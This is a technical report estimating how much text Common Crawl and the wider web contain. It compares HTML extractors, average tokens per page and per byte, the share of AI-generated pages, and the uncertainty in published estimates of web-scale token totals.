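Host name counts also suggest that Common Crawl has discovered only a small part of what Google has. Zyppy quotes Illyes as saying that Google checks the robots.txt files of about 4 billion host names every day. Common Crawl's latest link graph has 250.6 million host names, or about 6 percent as many. Both numbers probably include many hosts with little or no useful text.

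### A guess at the missing text

The blog Educating Silicon tries to estimate how much useful text Common Crawl lacks. Its author first assumed that the archive contained most of the HTML text worth using for training. After several readers objected, the author added a correction noting that Common Crawl had received only about $4 million in 15 years and that Google and Bing certainly have more comprehensive indexes. Using "extremely crude reasoning", the author estimates that the rest of the web could supply another 30 to 75 trillion tokens of useful English text, and 65 to 160 trillion across all languages. The correction seems to present the second range as text missing from Common Crawl, but a summary table gives almost the same range for all high-quality web text.

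The English figures are clearer. The author compares them with FineWeb, a filtered collection of English text from Common Crawl that has 15 trillion tokens. Adding the guess of 30 to 75 trillion tokens for the missing text gives a total of 45 to 90 trillion, so Common Crawl would hold 17 to 33 percent. This is close to the 19 to 30 percent index coverage implied by an index of 250 to 400 billion pages. However, FineWeb contains many repeated texts, and the author estimates that removing them all would leave 3 to 4 trillion tokens. If the guess for the missing text excludes repeats, Common Crawl's share of useful English text falls to 4 to 12 percent.

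## How text extraction changes the amount of text per page

The total amount of web text depends on the number of pages and the amount of text on each one. The amount per page depends partly on whether the extraction software keeps all visible text or removes boilerplate such as menus, footers and advertisements.

### One page, four extractions

Suppose a local history society has a web page about an old toll bridge. The page has a menu of 60 links, an article of eight paragraphs, a table of tolls, reader comments, and a footer with a copyright notice and more links. The table below shows how many bytes of this page's text each extraction method would keep if its rules worked as intended.

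| Part of the page | All visible text | Resiliparse (main text) | Trafilatura | jusText |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Menu | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Article | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Table of tolls | 600 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Comments | 900 | 900 | 900 | 500 |
| Footer | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 3,500 |

Common Crawl's WET files correspond to the column for all visible text.

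Resiliparse is a fast extraction program with two modes. By default it keeps all visible text, skipping only scripts, style instructions and a few other invisible elements. In its main-content mode it uses a list of rules to delete HTML elements that look like navigation blocks, sidebars, footers, hidden elements or certain advertisements. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* guide runs a tiny sample page through both modes. The default output includes the page's two menu links and copyright line, which the main-content output omits.

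Trafilatura uses XPath expressions, which are patterns that pick out parts of an HTML page, to exclude menus and locate the body of the article. It then checks each remaining element's type, text length and link density (the share of its text that is inside links). If the result seems faulty, Trafilatura tries two other extractors as backups, according to NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html extractors.trafilatura*, a reference page for software that includes the tool. Trafilatura's *Core functions* page lists comments and tables as included by default, so the tool keeps the bridge page's comments and table.

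jusText relies much more on the wording. Jan Pomikálek developed it at Masaryk University for cleaning large collections of text, and it is meant to keep full sentences. It works in two stages, which Docs.rs' *justext 0.2.0* describes for a version in the Rust programming language:

1. jusText classifies each paragraph by its length, its link density and its share of stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "of".
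2. It settles the doubtful cases by looking at the neighbouring paragraphs.

With the default thresholds in NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.stages.text.download.html_extractors.justext*, jusText classifies a paragraph as boilerplate if more than 20 percent of its text is in links. It classifies a paragraph as main text if it has few links, more than 200 characters and at least 32 percent stopwords. A paragraph of fewer than 70 characters is too short to classify by itself, so jusText removes a one-line comment between two "Reply" links along with the links. It also removes a table of tolls, which has hardly any stopwords and no sentences.

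*DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of building training data, shows several real web pages as extracted by three of these methods. One is a *New York Times* list of flea markets from 1990. The WET version surrounds the list with dozens of menu items, from "Crossword" to "Gift Subscriptions". Resiliparse removes nearly all of them but keeps the date and a notice about the newspaper's archive, which Trafilatura also removes. On a page from a question-and-answer site, the WET text includes the titles of more than twenty unrelated questions, while Trafilatura repeats the opening question, so an extractor can add text as well as lose it.

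### Measured differences before filtering

*DataComp-LM* also measured the average length of the text from ten WARC files, before any filtering. The WET versions, which keep boilerplate, averaged 2,824 tokens per page. Resiliparse and Trafilatura, which remove it, averaged 1,329 and 1,179. The WET text was therefore more than twice as long as the text from either program, while Resiliparse's text was 13 percent longer than Trafilatura's.

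*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) found a similar gap for Portuguese pages. Keeping all the text in the HTML gave about 100 billion tokens per crawl, while Trafilatura gave about 45 billion. These figures are averages over three snapshots from 2021 and 2022, and they cover only pages for which Common Crawl's metadata lists Portuguese as one of the languages, about 2 percent of a typical crawl. The larger figure comes from BeautifulSoup, a general program for reading HTML, not from WET files.

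The ratio of 2.2 is probably more reliable than the totals. Almeida and colleagues report that removing duplicates within each crawl eliminated 40 percent of the pages on average. Yet their finished collection has 126 billion tokens from the three crawls, or 42 billion per crawl, only slightly less than the 45 billion they started with. Either the duplicates were nearly all very short pages, or the figures refer to somewhat different sets of pages.

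In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) ran Resiliparse and Trafilatura on the same 10,000 WARC files from the December 2025 snapshot. Resiliparse produced 279.4 billion tokens and Trafilatura 136.7 billion, a ratio of 2.04, compared with 1.13 in *DataComp-LM*. The ratio was about 1.5 for English text and 2.2 for all other text.

*FLUX* probably reports a higher ratio than *DataComp-LM* (2.04 compared with 1.13) because Gowtham and colleagues ran Resiliparse in its default mode, which keeps the menus. The higher ratio would then be another comparison of all visible text with main text, and it would fit the other two results well. Another possible reason is that Trafilatura returns nothing for some pages. These pages lower the totals in *FLUX* but don't affect the averages in *DataComp-LM*, which include only pages with some output. But to explain the whole difference, Trafilatura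 would have to fail on about 45 percent of the pages that Resiliparse can extract, which seems far too many.

An estimate of total web text has to account for pages from which the extractor returns nothing. Suppose an extractor returns 1,000 tokens for each of 80 pages and nothing for another 20. The average is 1,000 tokens over the pages with output, but 800 over all 100. Multiplying the count of all URLs by 1,000 instead of 800 would make the total 25 percent too high.

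The risk of losing entire pages is probably greatest with jusText. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports that jusText's stopword rule removes pages that lack recognisable signs of a language, so more pages remain after extraction with Resiliparse or Trafilatura. A page of prices or sports results can easily have no stopwords.

### What happens after filtering

*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of the three tools, but it does not measure text per page. The study extracted text from one set of raw Common Crawl pages with each tool, using Resiliparse in main-content mode and the other two with their default settings. It then applied the same filters to each version, including rules against junk text, near-duplicate removal, and a classifier that keeps only the 11 percent of pages with the highest quality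 scores.

After filtering, Resiliparse's version had 193 billion tokens, Trafilatura's had 135 billion and jusText's had 124 billion. Resiliparse's total is 43 percent more than Trafilatura's, whereas *DataComp-LM* found a 13 percent gap between the two before filtering. The samples differ, but filtering probably accounts for much of the increase. A filter receives only the extracted text, so a leftover menu or a missing paragraph can determine whether a page passes. These totals therefore depend on both how much text each tool extracts from a page and how many pages pass the filter, so they don't measure raw tokens per page.

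The tools also led to very different selections of pages. Only 39 percent of the pages that survived under at least one tool survived under more than one. The differences were partly systematic, since on about 27 percent of domains with at least 50 surviving pages, a single tool accounted for at least 60 percent of those pages.

Li and colleagues used this to get more training data from the same crawl. They combined the three selections, keeping one version of each page, which raised the yield from 193 to 283 billion tokens, or 47 percent. In a run on twice as much data, they also had the classifier keep the top 15 percent of Trafilatura and jusText pages instead of the top 11. This raised the yield from 386 to 662 billion tokens, or 71 percent. Removing near-duplicates again reduced the gain to 58 percent.

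A gain of that size would help a developer short of training data, but it wouldn't increase a raw total, because the additional tokens come mostly from pages that a raw total already includes. The filters had rejected those pages when Li and colleagues used only one tool.

### Extraction with neural models

Rules fail on pages with unusual layouts, and several groups have trained small language models to extract the text instead. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model labels each block of a page "main" or "other". Software then copies the main blocks from the original page, so the model can't invent text. *Dripper* (2025) describes a similar method with a model of the same size.

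Running a model on every page in Common Crawl would cost too much. Ma and colleagues therefore group pages that share a template, such as all the product pages of one shop, and run the model on one page from each group. They turn its output into ordinary rules and apply those to the rest of the group. By their count, 300 billion pages fall into about 1.2 billion groups, so the model processes only 0.4 percent of the pages.

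On 800,000 pages, the text extracted by MinerU-HTML was on average 1.16 times as long as Trafilatura's. After the same filtering of two full snapshots, 372 billion tokens remained with MinerU-HTML and 317 billion with Trafilatura, a difference of 17 percent. Some of the additional length may be formatting, since MinerU-HTML writes complicated tables as HTML code. But a language model that compared the two versions of each page preferred MinerU-HTML's in 72 percent of cases, when the results were weighted to match the whole collection. Much of the rest is therefore probably real content that Trafilatura missed.

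Neural extractors don't always outperform rule-based ones. In *WCXB* (2026), a test of extraction on several types of page, the neural model MinerU-HTML has a higher overall score than Resiliparse or Trafilatura, but ReaderLM-v2, a larger neural model, ranks below several rule-based tools.

The same test shows that the rule-based tools face a tradeoff between keeping main text and removing boilerplate. For each page, the test has some phrases that belong in the main text and others that are boilerplate. Trafilatura's output contained 69.5 percent of the main-text phrases and 6.6 percent of the boilerplate phrases, while Resiliparse's contained 74.5 percent and 22.8 percent. These figures cover only selected phrases, but they suggest that both tools miss a good deal of what people wrote. An average of text per page based on either tool could be too low even as a measure of main text.

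### Tables, code and PDFs

Text extractors can easily lose tables and code because they don't look like ordinary prose. Li and colleagues found that jusText generally removes tables altogether and often leaves out code. Trafilatura is designed to keep a table's rows and columns but sometimes loses the cells' contents. On a fan site's page about a Pokémon character, it kept the notes around a long table of moves but lost most of the moves. Resiliparse kept the moves but ran some columns together.

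To test whether this affects training, Li and colleagues trained language models on each tool's version of pages with data tables. On questions about tables, the model trained on Resiliparse's text scored 11.9, compared with 3.7 for Trafilatura's and 1.6 for jusText's. The differences were smaller for code. In one experiment, adding pages with code raised the average programming score from 22.5 to 25.0 with Resiliparse and 24.0 with Trafilatura, but lowered it to 21.4 with jusText.

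These scores can't be converted into the share of text lost. A model may do badly on tables because the numbers are missing, or because they are all there but in the wrong order. The same is true of the scores that Ma and colleagues give for code, where 1 means a perfect copy. Their measure also penalises lost indentation and other formatting, so Trafilatura's score of 0.13 doesn't mean that it loses 87 percent of the code.

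The effect of these losses on a total depends on what the pages contain. Dropping the table from the bridge page removes 600 of 4,500 bytes, or 13 percent of the main text. On a page of football statistics, jusText might leave almost nothing. Estimating the average loss for the whole web would require knowing what share of text is in tables and code, and how much of that text each tool drops.

All these comparisons use HTML pages, so they don't measure how much text is lost from PDFs. CCBot collects few PDFs, so leaving them out probably has little effect on the total for Common Crawl, but it could matter more in an estimate for Google's index.

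### Choosing an extractor for a total

Developers of language models have mostly stopped using WET files. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains that the files contained too much menu text and that models trained on Trafilatura's output did better. In *Blu-WERP*, models trained on the output of each of the three tools had average test scores of 44.0 to 44.7 percent, compared with 40.6 percent for WET text. These are reasons to avoid WET text in training, but they don't make it a poor measure of how much text there is.

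WET files are the natural choice for a raw total of everything visible on web pages, but that total counts a site's menu and footer once for every page. If the history society has 1,000 pages like the one about the bridge, their menus and footers add 2.5 million bytes to the total, although they contain only 2,500 bytes of distinct text. An extractor that removes boilerplate is better for estimating how much people have written, although it also removes some of the writing.

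The choice of extractor changes the estimate by a factor of about two. Based on the averages in *DataComp-LM*, pages with 100 trillion tokens of WET text would yield about 47 trillion with Resiliparse and 42 trillion with Trafilatura, if every page gave some output. An average amount of text per page is therefore of little use without the name of the extractor and, for Resiliparse, the mode. Resiliparse extracts 7,000 bytes of text from the bridge page in one mode and 4,500 in the other.

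## The average number of tokens on a page

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the average web page has 1,750 tokens, dividing 7,000 bytes of plain text per page by four bytes per token. The figure for bytes per token is the less certain of the two. Its 95 percent interval runs from 2 to 5, a factor of 2.5, while the interval for text per page runs from 6,100 to 8,200 bytes, a factor of 1.3. A page with 7,000 bytes of text could therefore have from 1,400 to 3,500 tokens.

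### Bytes of text per page

The average page in Common Crawl had about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021, and these two averages are the ends of the interval. The interval therefore accounts for the growth of pages between those years, but not for errors that affect every year, such as extraction software leaving in too much text.

A value in the middle suits an archive whose pages date from many years, but it is probably too low for the pages online today. Villalobos and colleagues found that the average grew 2 to 4 percent a year. Five more years at those rates would bring it to between 9,000 and 10,000 bytes in 2026, or about 2,300 to 2,500 tokens at four bytes per token.

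The August 2026 snapshot allows a rough check. Paris and colleagues report 360 TiB of uncompressed content in 2.14 billion captures, or about 185,000 bytes per capture, most of it HTML code. The WET files, which hold the plain text, take up 5.84 TiB in compressed form. Per capture, this is

$$\frac{5.84 \times 1.1 \times 10^{12}}{2.14 \times 10^{9}} \approx 3{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

If pages average 7,000 bytes of text, compression must have shrunk the text by a factor of 2.3. The factor would be 2.7 for an average of 8,200 bytes and 3.3 for 10,000. All three are plausible for gzip, the compression format of these files, so the check can't settle whether 7,000 or 10,000 is closer, though it could show that 20,000 is far too high. The October 2025 snapshot doesn't settle it either, because the figures from Çelikkanat and colleagues give almost the same compressed size, 3,100 bytes per capture.

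Anyone could find the actual ratio by unpacking some of the snapshot's 100,000 WET files, each holding the text of about 21,000 pages. The count should leave out the technical header that precedes each page's text.

A page's raw size is a worse guide to how much text it contains, because sites can add scripts and styling without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues put the total size of a page at 10 to 20 times that of its plain text, which would mean 9,000 to 18,500 bytes of text on the average page of August 2026. But the ratio may have risen since they wrote. If the average page has 7,000 bytes of text, the ratio would now be 26.

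### Tokens per byte

Villalobos and colleagues use OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer, which, like many tokenizers, builds its vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text, and joins that pair into a new token. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a fixed size. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other languages tend to stay in several pieces.

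The language also affects the number of bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for web pages, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and most Chinese characters three. A Russian page therefore has nearly twice as many bytes as an English page with the same number of letters.

Villalobos and colleagues list characters per token rather than bytes, which complicates the evidence for four bytes per token. With cl100k_base, they give 4.41 for a cleaned collection of web pages, 2.25 for mathematics problems and 2.1 for Chinese poetry. In English, the number of characters and the number of bytes are nearly the same. But 2.1 Chinese characters, at three bytes each, would be 6.3 bytes, above the top of the interval. The 2.1 may be a number of bytes instead, since cl100k_base often needs at least one token for each Chinese character.

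The choice of tokenizer makes little difference for English prose but a large difference for code. On a collection of books, GPT-2's tokenizer averages 4.15 characters per token and cl100k_base averages 4.31. On code, the averages are 2.53 and 3.78, so a million characters come to about 395,000 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer and 265,000 with cl100k_base.

The difference may be even larger for text in many languages. Gowtham and colleagues report two token counts, 279.5 billion and 504.5 billion, for their extractor, Apex, on 10,000 WARC files from the December 2025 snapshot. English text accounts for almost none of the gap, with 54.0 billion tokens in one count and 57.9 billion in the other, while the total for all other languages roughly doubles. The two counts could come from different versions of the extractor or from different tokenizers. The lower count uses o200k_base, a more recent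 OpenAI tokenizer. For training, they used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of only about 50,000, which would split most non-English text into smaller pieces.

An average for several languages has to be an average of tokens per byte, weighted by each language's share of the bytes. Suppose half of all text has 4.4 bytes per token and the other half 2.4. Averaging those two numbers gives 3.4 bytes per token, or about 2,060 tokens for a page of 7,000 bytes. The correct calculation is

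$$7{,}000 \times \left(\frac{0.5}{4.4} + \frac{0.5}{2.4}\right) \approx 2{,}250 \text{ tokens}$$

English made up only about a fifth of the tokens that Gowtham and colleagues extracted with Resiliparse, so a ratio that comes mostly from English text could be wrong for most of the web's tokens.

### Averages from large collections

Dividing a collection's total tokens by its number of documents gives the average without a conversion from bytes. RedPajama-V2 is the largest collection of nearly unfiltered text for which both totals are available. Weber, Fu and colleagues (*RedPajama*, 2024) built it from 84 Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2014 and 2023. It covers English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and has 123.7 trillion tokens in 113.3 billion documents, or about 1,090 tokens per document. A page that CCBot captured in ten snapshots can count as ten documents.

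The text in RedPajama-V2 comes from WET files, for which *DataComp-LM* measured a much higher average of 2,824 tokens. Much of the gap probably comes from CCNet, the software Weber and colleagues used to process the files. CCNet deletes paragraphs that recur within a batch of pages, including many menus and footers. The RedPajama-V2 average therefore underestimates the amount of visible text on a page, even though no one has filtered the collection for quality.

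Its English documents average about 1,030 tokens and its Spanish ones 1,380. The Mistral tokenizer may split Spanish words into more pieces than English ones, so the Spanish pages don't necessarily contain more writing.

DCLM-Pool, the raw collection behind *DataComp-LM*, also includes repeated captures. It contains the text that Resiliparse extracted from all 5.1 million WARC files of 2013 to 2022, with one output file for each WARC file. The project's average of 1,329 tokens per page for text extracted with Resiliparse comes from only ten WARC files, though each holds tens of thousands of pages.

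The token counts in *FLUX* give an average for the December 2025 snapshot, which has 2.16 billion captures. If Common Crawl divided it into 100,000 WARC files, as it did the snapshots of October 2025 and August 2026, the 10,000 files that Gowtham and colleagues processed hold about 216 million captures. Resiliparse extracted 279.4 billion tokens from them, or about 1,290 per capture, and Trafilatura extracted 136.7 billion, or about 630 per capture. Resiliparse probably kept the menus in this test. At four bytes per token, Resiliparse's average is about 5,200 bytes, well below 7,000.

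Filtered collections are a poor guide to the length of raw pages, because filters remove pages of some lengths more than others. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on a language model, describes 6.4 billion English documents from 99 snapshots. They average 544 words, or roughly 680 tokens, and exclude documents with fewer than 40 or more than 100,000 words. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a collection from Arquivo.pt, Portugal's web archive, with 41 billion tokens in 24.6 million documents. These average about 1,670 tokens, two and a half times the K2-V2 figure. Most of the Portuguese text comes from news media and blogs, and GPT-2's tokenizer, which suits English best, probably raises the token count.

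| Collection | Text | Tokenizer | Repeated captures | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| RedPajama-V2 (Weber and colleagues) | WET, after CCNet | Mistral | Included | 1,090 |
| December 2025 sample (Gowtham and colleagues) | Resiliparse | o200k_base | One snapshot only | 1,290 |
| December 2025 sample (Gowtham and colleagues) | Trafilatura | o200k_base | One snapshot only | 630 |
| English web text in *K2-V2* | WARC text, filtered | Converted from words | Removed | 680 |
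| *Fine PT-PT Web* | Arquivo.pt, filtered | GPT-2 | Removed | 1,670 |

Villalobos and colleagues' figure of 1,750 tokens is higher than any of these averages, but the table has no average for complete WET text. The figure falls between *DataComp-LM*'s 2,824 tokens and the 1,290 from Resiliparse, so it is a reasonable value for all visible text but too high as an average for main text.

### How many captures have any main text

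The Trafilatura average of 630 tokens is about half of the 1,179 that *DataComp-LM* measured with the same tool. A large random sample of Common Crawl's pages explains most of the difference.

Adam Visokay and colleagues drew this sample for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, using all 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026. They ranked the domains in each crawl by PageRank, a score based on how many domains link to a domain and how important those domains are. They split the ranking into six groups and drew about 20,000 domains per crawl. The top group has only around 900 domains, so they took all of them. They picked pages at random within each chosen domain.

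This design gives every page a known chance of selection. If a domain had a 1 in 100 chance and the researchers took 10 of its 500 pages, each of those pages had a 1 in 5,000 chance and stands for 5,000 pages. This weighting keeps well-linked domains, which are deliberately oversampled, from distorting an average.

A page was eligible if CCBot had captured it successfully and Trafilatura found at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words). Of 194.9 billion captures, 112.7 billion, or 58 percent, met this standard. The share in individual crawls ranged from 54.7 to 63.1 percent.

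If 42 percent of captures have almost no main text, an average of 630 tokens over all captures means about 1,090 over the other 58 percent. Allowing 125 tokens, or about 500 characters, for each capture with almost no main text lowers this to about 1,000. Both figures are fairly close to *DataComp-LM*'s average of 1,179 for pages with some output. Multiplying 1,090 by the number of all URLs would overstate the main text by up to 72 percent.

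The researchers plan to release the text of the sampled pages, more than five million in all. Anyone could then calculate the average length of eligible pages for each language and crawl, and its margin of error. The release would not include menus or the pages that failed the 500-character test.

### Why the mean belongs in the formula

The formula requires the mean because multiplying the median by the number of pages does not give the total. In web text, the median page length is much smaller than the mean because most pages are short and a few are extremely long.

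In the same sample, 54 percent of eligible pages in August 2026 had at least 300 words, so the median eligible page was only a little longer, perhaps 400 tokens, while the mean was about 1,000. The gap is wider across all captures. Because 42 percent are ineligible, the median capture is one of the shortest eligible pages, with roughly 80 to 150 words, or 100 to 190 tokens. Estimating the total from this median instead of the mean of 630 tokens would give less than a third of the actual total.

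Long pages also make the mean hard to measure from a small sample. Suppose one page in 10,000 has 5 million bytes of text, close to CCBot's current limit, and the others average 7,000. The true mean is then about 7,500 bytes. A random sample of 1,000 pages has about a 90 percent chance of containing none of the giant pages, in which case its mean is about 7,000. If it contains one, its mean is about 12,000. A sample of a million pages would contain about 100 giant pages, and its mean would usually be within 1 percent of the true mean. Weber and colleagues estimated their token counts from a sample of 100 million documents, which is ample.

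Cutting off long pages lowers the mean without changing the median. A document of 100,000 words, the upper limit in *K2-V2*, is as long as 184 average documents in that collection. A raw total has to include even longer documents. Common Crawl's old 1 MiB limit lowers the averages from older snapshots in the same way.

### Captures and distinct URLs

The formula also needs an average over distinct URLs, and a collection with repeated captures gives extra weight to the pages that CCBot visits most. If $L$ is the length of a page's text and $k$ is the number of times CCBot has captured it, the average over captures is

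$$\bar L_{\text{captures}} = \bar L + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(k, L)}{\bar k}$$

Here $\bar L$ is the average over URLs and $\bar k$ is the average number of captures per URL. The covariance is positive if frequently captured pages tend to be long. If they tend to be short, like the front page in the earlier example, the covariance is negative and the average over captures is too low.

RedPajama-V2 shows roughly how large this error is for real pages. Weber and colleagues removed exact copies from the roughly 29 percent of its documents that most resemble Wikipedia. The average fell from 1,550 tokens to 1,460 because the removed copies were longer than the rest, averaging about 1,690 tokens. Including the copies therefore raised the average by 6 percent.

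This test is only partial because it compared texts, not URLs. Short pages that change often don't leave exact copies, so they could still have too much weight in the lower average. But an error of this size is small compared with the uncertainty about tokens per byte.

A researcher with a random sample of captures can correct for repeated visits by weighting each capture by $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of times its URL was captured. A URL with nine captures then has the same total weight as a URL with one. Common Crawl's public index lists every capture of a URL, so $k$ is easy to look up.

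### How much of the text comes from AI

Estimating the amount of human-written text requires subtracting the text written by language models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that about 24 percent of eligible pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited, with a 95 percent interval of 22.9 to 24.4 percent. The share was close to zero before 2022, and since January 2025 it has risen by about 8 percentage points a year.

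Programs that detect AI text make many mistakes, so the share of pages they flag is not a good estimate of the share that contain AI text. The researchers ran their main detector on 30 crawls from before 2022, when the web had very little AI text. It flagged 4.5 percent of English pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. They treated these flags as false alarms and used the rates to correct the later results. They also corrected for AI text that the detector misses. Misses are common outside English, where the detector caught only 36 percent of AI-generated texts in a test.

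The 24 percent is a share of eligible pages, not of tokens, and eligible pages make up a little over half of all captures. AI text appeared on 30 percent of pages with at least 300 words and on 15 to 17 percent of shorter ones. If eligible pages average around 1,000 tokens, the longer pages must hold about 90 percent of the text. Pages with AI text would then account for about 29 percent of tokens, if they are as long as other pages in their length group.

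Language has the opposite effect, because AI text appeared on 33 percent of pages entirely in English and 17 percent of pages with no English, and most of the web's tokens are not in English. The contrast between long and short pages is also uncertain, because the estimate assumes that the detector catches AI text equally well at every length, but detectors generally do worse on short texts.

A long article that a person wrote and a model edited counts as a page with AI text. Even an exact share of tokens on these pages would therefore not equal the share that language models wrote, and subtracting 24 or 29 percent from a token total could remove a good deal of human writing.

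## From pages to a total, and how uncertain it is

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl's pages contain 130 trillion tokens of text and the indexed web contains 510 trillion, without adjusting for quality. Multiplying 75 billion URLs by 7,000 bytes per page and dividing by four bytes per token gives 131 trillion tokens, which matches the Common Crawl estimate after rounding. The same calculation with 250 billion pages gives 438 trillion tokens for the indexed web, and the published estimate is 17 percent higher.

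| Population | Median (trillions of tokens) | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 | 2.6 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 | 16 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 | 2.7 |

The interval for Common Crawl comes almost entirely from uncertainty in the number of bytes per token. Using five bytes per token instead of four gives 105 trillion tokens, and using two gives 263 trillion. These totals are close to the ends of the published interval, so Villalobos and colleagues seem to have treated the 75 billion URLs as exact.

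The totals for Common Crawl and the indexed web use the same text per page and the same bytes per token, so an error in either value changes both totals by the same factor. Their ratio therefore depends only on the page counts. If the indexed web has 100 to 1,200 billion pages, it has between 1.3 and 16 times as much text as Common Crawl, even though the intervals for the two totals overlap.

The interval for the whole-web total is narrow for such a poorly measured quantity. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They assume that the average user uploaded the same amount in every earlier year, and add up the years. The total equals about ten years of uploads at the 2024 rate. Its interval is proportionally about as wide as the range for 2024 alone, so it includes almost no added uncertainty from changes in how much people write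 or from text they have since deleted.

The Reddit figures, which serve as a check on the other platforms, also seem to contain an arithmetic error. The paper lists 60,000 posts a day at 48 tokens each and 500,000 comments a day at 21 tokens each. That comes to about 5 billion tokens a year, but the paper uses 75 billion. With 5 billion, the whole-web total based on Reddit would fall from 140 trillion tokens to about 9 trillion.

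### How the simulation works

Villalobos and colleagues calculated their intervals by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this many times. The median of the results is the central estimate, and the range containing the middle 95 percent is the interval.

The values picked in one round might be 400 billion pages, 6,800 bytes per page and 3.5 bytes per token, which give a total of 777 trillion tokens. In the next round, they might be 180 billion pages, 7,300 bytes per page and 4.2 bytes per token, which give 313 trillion.

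The random values come from log-normal distributions, so their logarithms follow a bell curve. This suits quantities that can't be negative and are as likely to be half the central estimate as twice it.

Log-normal inputs also make the simulation unnecessary. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so the total is log-normal too. Its median is the product of the inputs' medians. If those were 250 billion pages, 7,000 bytes per page and a quarter of a token per byte, the simulation should have given a median of about 438 trillion tokens.

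### Why the published median is higher

Chance can't explain the gap between 438 and 510 trillion unless the simulation used very few rounds. With 1,000 rounds, the random error in the median would be about 3 percent.

A more likely cause is that the published inputs don't fit log-normal distributions. In such a distribution, the median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the interval. For the number of pages, that is

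$$\sqrt{100 \times 1{,}200} \approx 346 \text{ billion}$$

and not 250 billion. For bytes per token it is √(2 × 5), or about 3.2, and not 4. Anyone who simulates these inputs as log-normal has to match either the published medians or the published intervals. Matching the intervals gives more pages and more tokens per byte, both of which raise the total.

| Inputs | Total (trillions of tokens) |
|---|---:|
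| Published medians for all three | 438 |
| Bytes per token centred on its interval, medians for the rest | 553 |
| Mean of 330 billion pages, medians for the rest | 578 |
| Pages centred on its interval, medians for the rest | 606 |
| All three centred on their intervals | 775 |

None of these gives 510 trillion, so the simulation may have used some compromise between medians and intervals. Three years of growth at 5 percent would come close, raising 438 trillion to 507 trillion, but Villalobos and colleagues present the page count as current in 2024, which leaves no growth to add. The paper does not explain the difference, but the code published with it should show how the inputs were set.

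Either number is a reasonable central estimate, since the 17 percent gap between them is small next to a 16-fold interval. The gap matters mainly to someone updating the total by replacing one input. If the other inputs are the published medians, the update should start from 438 trillion.

### Which factor matters most

The logarithms also show how much each input contributes to the uncertainty. A 95 percent interval spans about 3.92 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of an input's logarithm is

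$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(\text{upper end} \,/\, \text{lower end})}{3.92}$$

If the inputs are independent, the variance of the total's logarithm is the sum of the three $\sigma^2$ values. The 3.92 is the same for every input, so each input's share of the variance is proportional to the squared logarithm of its ratio.

| Input | 95% interval | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio | Squared | Share of variance |
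|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pages | 100 to 1,200 billion | 12 | 2.48 | 6.17 | 87% |
| Bytes per token | 2 to 5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 12% |
| Bytes per page | 6,100 to 8,200 | 1.34 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 1% |

The squares add up to 7.10. Taking the square root and then exponentiating gives a ratio of about 14 between the upper and lower ends of the interval for the total, a little less than the published 16.

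An exact page count would reduce this ratio from 14 to 2.6. An exact number of bytes per token would reduce it only to 12, and an exact page length would hardly change it. Better sampling of page lengths would therefore help little with the indexed web until someone has a better count of its pages. If a competitor ever receives the court-ordered list of URLs in Google's index and publishes the number of URLs, that number would reduce the uncertainty more than any study of Common Crawl.

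The sources of uncertainty rank differently for Common Crawl. Its URL count is fairly well known, so bytes per token accounts for about 91 percent of the remaining variance in the total and page length for 9 percent. Anyone can download the files needed to measure both.

This breakdown assumes the errors in the inputs are unrelated, but language affects more than one input. If Google's index contained less English than Common Crawl, it would have more pages than estimated and could also have more tokens per byte. Errors that push the total in the same direction like this widen the interval.

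### An updated total for Common Crawl

CCBot has now captured about 95 billion distinct URLs. The calculation below, which is new to this report, updates the Common Crawl total to November 2026.

Pages have become longer over time, so the 20 billion URLs added since the 75 billion estimate need a higher average than the old ones, around 9,500 bytes. Keeping 7,000 bytes for the older URLs gives

$$\frac{75 \text{ billion} \times 7{,}000 + 20 \text{ billion} \times 9{,}500}{4} \approx 179 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

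About 35 trillion of the 48 trillion tokens added to the original 131 trillion come from the additional URLs, and the other 13 trillion come from the greater length of the pages at those URLs. The total would be 143 trillion tokens at five bytes per token and 358 trillion at two. Applying 9,500 bytes to all 95 billion URLs would give 226 trillion, which is too high because most of the archive's URLs date from years when pages were shorter.

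The update still counts all visible text, including menus. Other measured averages give quite different totals for the same 95 billion URLs:

| Average used | Tokens per page | Total (trillions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| WET text, *DataComp-LM* | 2,824 | 268 |
| Visible text, older and newer pages combined | 1,880 | 179 |
| Resiliparse, December 2025 sample | 1,290 | 123 |
| Trafilatura, December 2025 sample | 630 | 60 |

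The lowest total, 60 trillion tokens, is the best available figure for main text. It already includes pages on which Trafilatura finds nothing, because 630 tokens is an average over all captures. The estimate assumes that pages from a single month in 2025 are typical of the whole archive. If older pages had less main text, just as they had less visible text, the total would be lower.

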